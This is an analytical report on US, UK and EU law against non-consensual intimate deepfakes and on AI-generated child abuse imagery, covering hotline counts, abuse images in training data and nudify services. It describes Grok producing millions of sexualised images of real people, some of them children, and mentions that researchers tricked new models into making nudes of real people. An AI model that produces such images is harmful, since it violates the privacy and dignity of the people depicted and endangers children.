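The main US federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. For a forgery of a minor, they must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

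Under the Act, publishing an image carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums. The maximums for threatening to publish a forgery are lower, at 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor, although the victim may be just as frightened. The Act does not prohibit making a forgery and keeping it.

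A digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. Suppose a man posts a realistic fake nude of a colleague with the word "fake" printed across it. His lawyer would argue that the word is part of the whole picture, so a reasonable person could tell that the picture is not authentic. A prosecutor would answer that the test concerns how the face and body look, since otherwise anybody could escape the law by adding a label. The Act does not mention labels, so the courts will have to decide. The defence looks stronger for a word across the image than for a caption beneath it, because a caption is not part of the depiction.

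The man's colleague may have an easier time getting the picture removed. The Act's removal section covers any "intimate visual depiction" that includes a person and was published without their consent. It never uses the term "digital forgery", and the FTC, which enforces it, reads it as covering images "real or fake". A platform could still argue that an invented body is not a depiction of her.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to offer a way to request removal. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A new fake made from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so the victim has to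 send a new request. The Swift post had 45 million views by the time it was removed after 17 hours, which would have been within the deadline.

A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC opened a complaints website on the first day. It had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, but Telegram was not among those it named. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies the next day over apparent non-compliance, but did not name them or formally find that they had broken the law.

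Criminal enforcement has moved faster. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced two arrests under the Act in the spring of 2026. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). A seizure removes a whole collection at once, without each woman having to request it, though the operators can reopen under another name.

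### Objections to the removal duty

The criminal provisions drew less opposition than the removal duty. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had campaigned for years for a federal crime, opposed the duty as Congress wrote it. Critics of the duty fear that platforms will take down lawful material, because they risk a fine if they wrongly leave an image up. They are immune from claims, however, if they remove an image in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

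The Act also gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. US copyright law, which has a similar takedown procedure, provides both. An ex-partner, a business rival or a campaigner against pornography could use the process to remove consensual work by adult performers. Supporters reply that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that an intimate image is easier to recognise than a copyright infringement. They also say that a few days offline does much less harm to a lawful publisher than a few days online does to a victim. That is a good argument for removing images first, but not for denying an appeal afterwards. Congress could add a right of appeal without changing the 48-hour limit.

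The Act exempts email but not private messages, and the FTC counts messaging apps among the services it covers. But on an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company cannot check a reported image or search for copies. Critics worry that companies will weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones to make sure they comply. Supporters can point out that the Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to find "known" copies, and it is doubtful that a private message counts as "published". Orrick considers the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear.

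The fear of selective enforcement stems from March 2025, when Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online, and dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Supporters answer that the law protects only people in intimate images, so it gives a politician no power over ordinary criticism, and that the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The law's wording does rule out most political uses, but the FTC can still pursue one platform and spare another, and outsiders cannot check its choices while the names of the dozen companies it warned remain secret.

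### Suing, and punishing the making of images

States passed laws against non-consensual intimate images before Congress did. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have some protection, but many do not cover images made with AI, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The federal Act covers the publication of these AI-made images, and its criminal provisions leave other laws in force.

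The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue the people responsible for a fake, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. It would also make clear that labelled nudes are covered, because a realistic fake would count as a forgery whatever its label or context indicated. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared a forgery, asked for and received one, or made or held one in order to share it. She could also sue someone who made a fake without meaning to share it, if he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and that making it was likely to harm her. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 where the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue.

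The bill has not become law. In November 2026 the campaigner and media personality Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to Washington to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House still had not voted by early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). If it does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the Senate will have to start again, as it did after 2024. Even if the bill becomes law, the right to sue will help only victims who can identify someone able to pay. According to the bill's own findings, victims may be unable to find out who made an image, and if it was a 15-year-old classmate, he or she is unlikely to have $150,000.

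England and Wales went further in criminal law. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a realistic fake, has been an offence there since January 2024. Creating such a fake of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, has also been an offence since February 2026. That change took effect weeks after people used X's chatbot Grok to digitally undress women on a large scale. Prosecutors must prove that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe otherwise. They need not prove that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to show the image to anyone.

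| Law | Making alone | Sharing | Possessing | Most severe basic penalty or award for a fake of an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | No | Yes | No | 2 years in prison |
| DEFIANCE Act (US, not yet law) | Yes, if harm was likely | Yes | Only with intent to share, or after requesting it | $250,000 in fixed damages |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 years in prison |
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes | No | 2 years in prison for sharing, 6 months for making |

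A ban on making images lets police act before a picture spreads, and the victim does not have to argue about whether the maker meant to humiliate her. But the ban is hard to enforce. Nobody has a reason to complain about a fake that stays on its maker's computer, so the police will usually learn of it only after he has shown it to someone or while they are searching his devices for something else.

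## AI-generated child abuse imagery and control of the tools

Hotlines search the internet for sexual imagery of children, whereas few organisations search for fake nudes of adults. The hotlines' counts are the main evidence of how much child sexual imagery AI now produces, but they are easy to misread.

### What the hotlines counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for such material and acts on reports from the public. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (March 2026) put the total for 2025 at 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, up 14% from 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen. The two totals are comparable because the 2024 figure, from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, leaves out cartoons and other non-photographic images, as the 2025 figure does.

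| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic AI images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| of which videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| of which still images (by subtraction) | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Non-photographic AI imagery, counted separately | 581 | 82 | −86% |

The March release nevertheless describes a "combined surge in still images and videos". A two-year total in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies a slightly lower figure for 2024, but even with that figure, stills fell by about 34%.

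That does not mean offenders made fewer stills. The total depends on where analysts search, and they believe some offenders switched to video when new open video models came out in 2025. Analysts also record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so as stills become more realistic, more of them are counted as photographs. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, identified AI stills made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

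The US figures look far larger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report suspected abuse material. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in training data, reported by Amazon | 1,100,000 |
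| The same, reported by other companies | 12,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate AI CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but no information on its nature | 133,000 |

For six months, journalists and senators took the number of "Generative AI" reports to NCMEC as proof of a flood of synthetic abuse imagery. Only about one in 200 of those reports is known to concern somebody who made or held AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies tick for quite different reasons. Amazon had scanned training data for matches with known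 abuse images, and said none of what it reported was AI-generated. It had also set the matching threshold so loosely that many reports were false alarms.

Companies also leave many AI-generated files unmarked, which leads to undercounting. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. Both figures omit AI-generated files that neither the companies nor NCMEC recognised.

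### Whether an image of no real child does harm

Ó Ciardha and Buckley (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject some people's arguments that wholly synthetic imagery has no victim and that it could keep offenders away from children. The case against such imagery has four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Much of the imagery involves a real child. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models in December 2025, some of which reproduced identified abuse victims or child actors. One woman, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have built models from pictures of the abuse. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The evidence on how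 victims fare comes mostly from cases involving real photographs. In a 2017 Canadian survey, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. Realistic fakes create the same reason for fear, but only when they show a real person's face.

Offenders also use the images to blackmail children. In some sextortion cases known to NCMEC, the offender fabricated a nude image of a child who had refused to send one. A critic can reply that the law already punishes the blackmail.

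AI-generated imagery takes up investigators' time because police who find a new image must work out whether a child needs rescuing. IWF analysts can often tell that a scene is synthetic only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. A defendant may also claim that genuine footage was made with AI, though the IWF says such defences are limited at present. The reasoning is sound, but the IWF doesn't say how long the delays are, and the burden may be modest as long as identified AI stills are 1% of its total.

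The claim that viewing leads to abuse has the weakest support. The IWF cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The respondents were anonymous dark web users, and the survey was not about AI imagery. Its results also cannot separate the effect of viewing from the sexual interest that led respondents to view. But the IWF says there is no evidence for the opposite theory, that synthetic images work as a safe substitute.

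### The American constitutional objection

US law makes the same distinction between real and invented children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban abuse images even if they are not legally obscene, because making them abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possession at home as well. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appear to show minors. The government had argued that offenders use such images to seduce children, that the images whet offenders' appetites, and that investigators cannot tell them from real ones. The Court found these arguments insufficient to justify the ban. It left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children, which nobody had challenged.

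Obscene material remains illegal to make or distribute, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who merely keep it at home. The Seventh Circuit applied these precedents to AI in *United States v. Anderegg* in August 2026. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic images of young children in sexual acts, and of sending some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images depict no actual child. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand.

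The judges admitted to "some concerns" about the old legal distinctions but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The ruling is narrow, since it protects neither sharing nor images of an identifiable child, but prosecutors in a home-possession case may have to prove that the child in a very realistic picture exists. British prosecutors do not have this problem because UK law bans possession of all such imagery, including cartoons.

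### Abuse images in the training data

Developers train image generators on pictures from the web, and some of those pictures showed children being abused. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists more than five billion links to images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained known abuse material. He used LAION's safety scores to pick out links likely to lead to pornography, then ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Searching for entries similar to the matches brought the total to 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links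 had gone dead and PhotoDNA detects only images already catalogued.

LAION withdrew the list, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched records from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford. This helped only models trained afterwards, because deleting a link does not change the parameters of a model that has already been trained.

### What a developer can still control

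A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request and every result. It can refuse a request, scan an image before delivering it, close an account and report the user. If a filter fails, the company can fix it for everyone at once. The IWF has seen offender forums warn members off such services, and even ban people who use them, for fear of being traced.

These controls don't work on an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The developer can take down the download page, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, but existing copies keep working. Any protection must therefore be in place before release, which is the argument for filtering the training data. Removing known abuse images is not enough. The IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of "child" and "sexual activity" separately can combine them, so developers have to keep sexual content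 and pictures of children out of the same training data.

The evidence that filtering training data works is encouraging but indirect. Stability AI removed most sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Users complained, and many who wanted explicit images kept using the older version, which suggests that the filter made a difference but could not undo the earlier release. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a more careful test on text models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed material related to biological weapons from the training data, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on it. The result applies only partly to image models, because nudity may be easier to restore to them than specialist biology is to a text model.

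### The nudify business and Grok

The publication *Indicator* studied 85 nudify websites in 2025 and found that they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that 18 of them had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The often-quoted figure of $36 million a year comes from doubling the top of that range.

These businesses depend on much larger companies. Of the 85 sites, 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps that could make such images in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads between them. Many were general image editors, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. In 2025 Meta sued the company behind one nudify app, CrushAI, after it repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's reviewers. The same year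 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms to cut off sellers of such tools, who would find a card processor harder to replace than a web address.

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, a chatbot owned by a large company, to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok published the results in the replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images, classified them with the help of AI and scaled up the result.

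The figure for children is therefore based on about 100 images. Chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction, and mistakes about age could shift it further. The group counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as "sexualised". It did not examine the requests, so the 3 million images include an unknown number that show invented or consenting people. The New York Times counted only images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days.

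X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access after the company promised safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations in January, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI, which makes Grok, stop producing the images. Because the company hosted Grok, it had every means of control described above, but it used them only after the outcry.

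### Promises and laws aimed at the tools

In April 2024 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and others adopted the Safety by Design principles, written by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Signatories commit to keeping abuse material out of training data, assessing models for child safety before release and continuing to act against misuse afterwards.

Amazon's scanning is the best-documented result. It removed the suspect material before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), so the promise about data had an effect. But Amazon's reports were useless to the police because they held almost no information on where the files came from, according to the head of the CyberTipline in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon says in Engadget's *Amazon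 discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes a significant improvement in early 2026. The principles are voluntary, and xAI was not an original signatory.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual abuse imagery of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers general chatbots and image generators as well as dedicated nudify tools (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Providers may not sell such systems or make them available in the EU, but a generator with adequate technical safeguards is exempt. National authorities enforce the ban, and in Germany the Federal Network Agency is responsible.

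Much depends on which safeguards count as adequate. Large providers already block requests for nudes of real people, but researchers reported in October 2026 that new models from OpenAI and Google could still be tricked into making them. A standard that required unbreakable safeguards would make every capable image generator illegal, while one that accepted any filter would let a nudify site stay open by adding a token one. A regulator could reasonably ask how often a safeguard fails under testing and how quickly the provider fixes it, but there are no decisions yet.

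The United Kingdom uses criminal law to control these tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on new offences covering nudify tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the IWF described it in March, made it a crime even to possess a tool that produces child abuse imagery. The government also planned to let approved bodies test whether models can produce such imagery. A developer who ran these tests without permission could be committing a crime. The IWF objects that companies still have no duty to test models before release.

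Minnesota has also legislated against nudification services, and xAI has challenged the law in court. An earlier 2025 version of the bill proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Two legal scholars told the Associated Press at the time that it was too broad to survive and would conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Erin Maye Quade, replied that it regulated conduct, not speech. Her argument is persuasive for a site whose only function is to undress strangers, but weaker for a general image editor, which people mostly use for lawful expression and whose operator might block art or consensual pictures to avoid a fine. Section 230 may help xAI less because Grok makes the picture itself, but courts have not settled how the law applies to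 AI output.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, warned that holding open-source developers liable for every misuse by strangers would stifle research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The EU rules address this by treating anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, as the provider of a new system and liable for it. This is fair to the original developer and works against a company that sells the modified version. It does little about an anonymous user who keeps a modified model on a laptop, so for open-weight models the choice of training data matters more than the ban.
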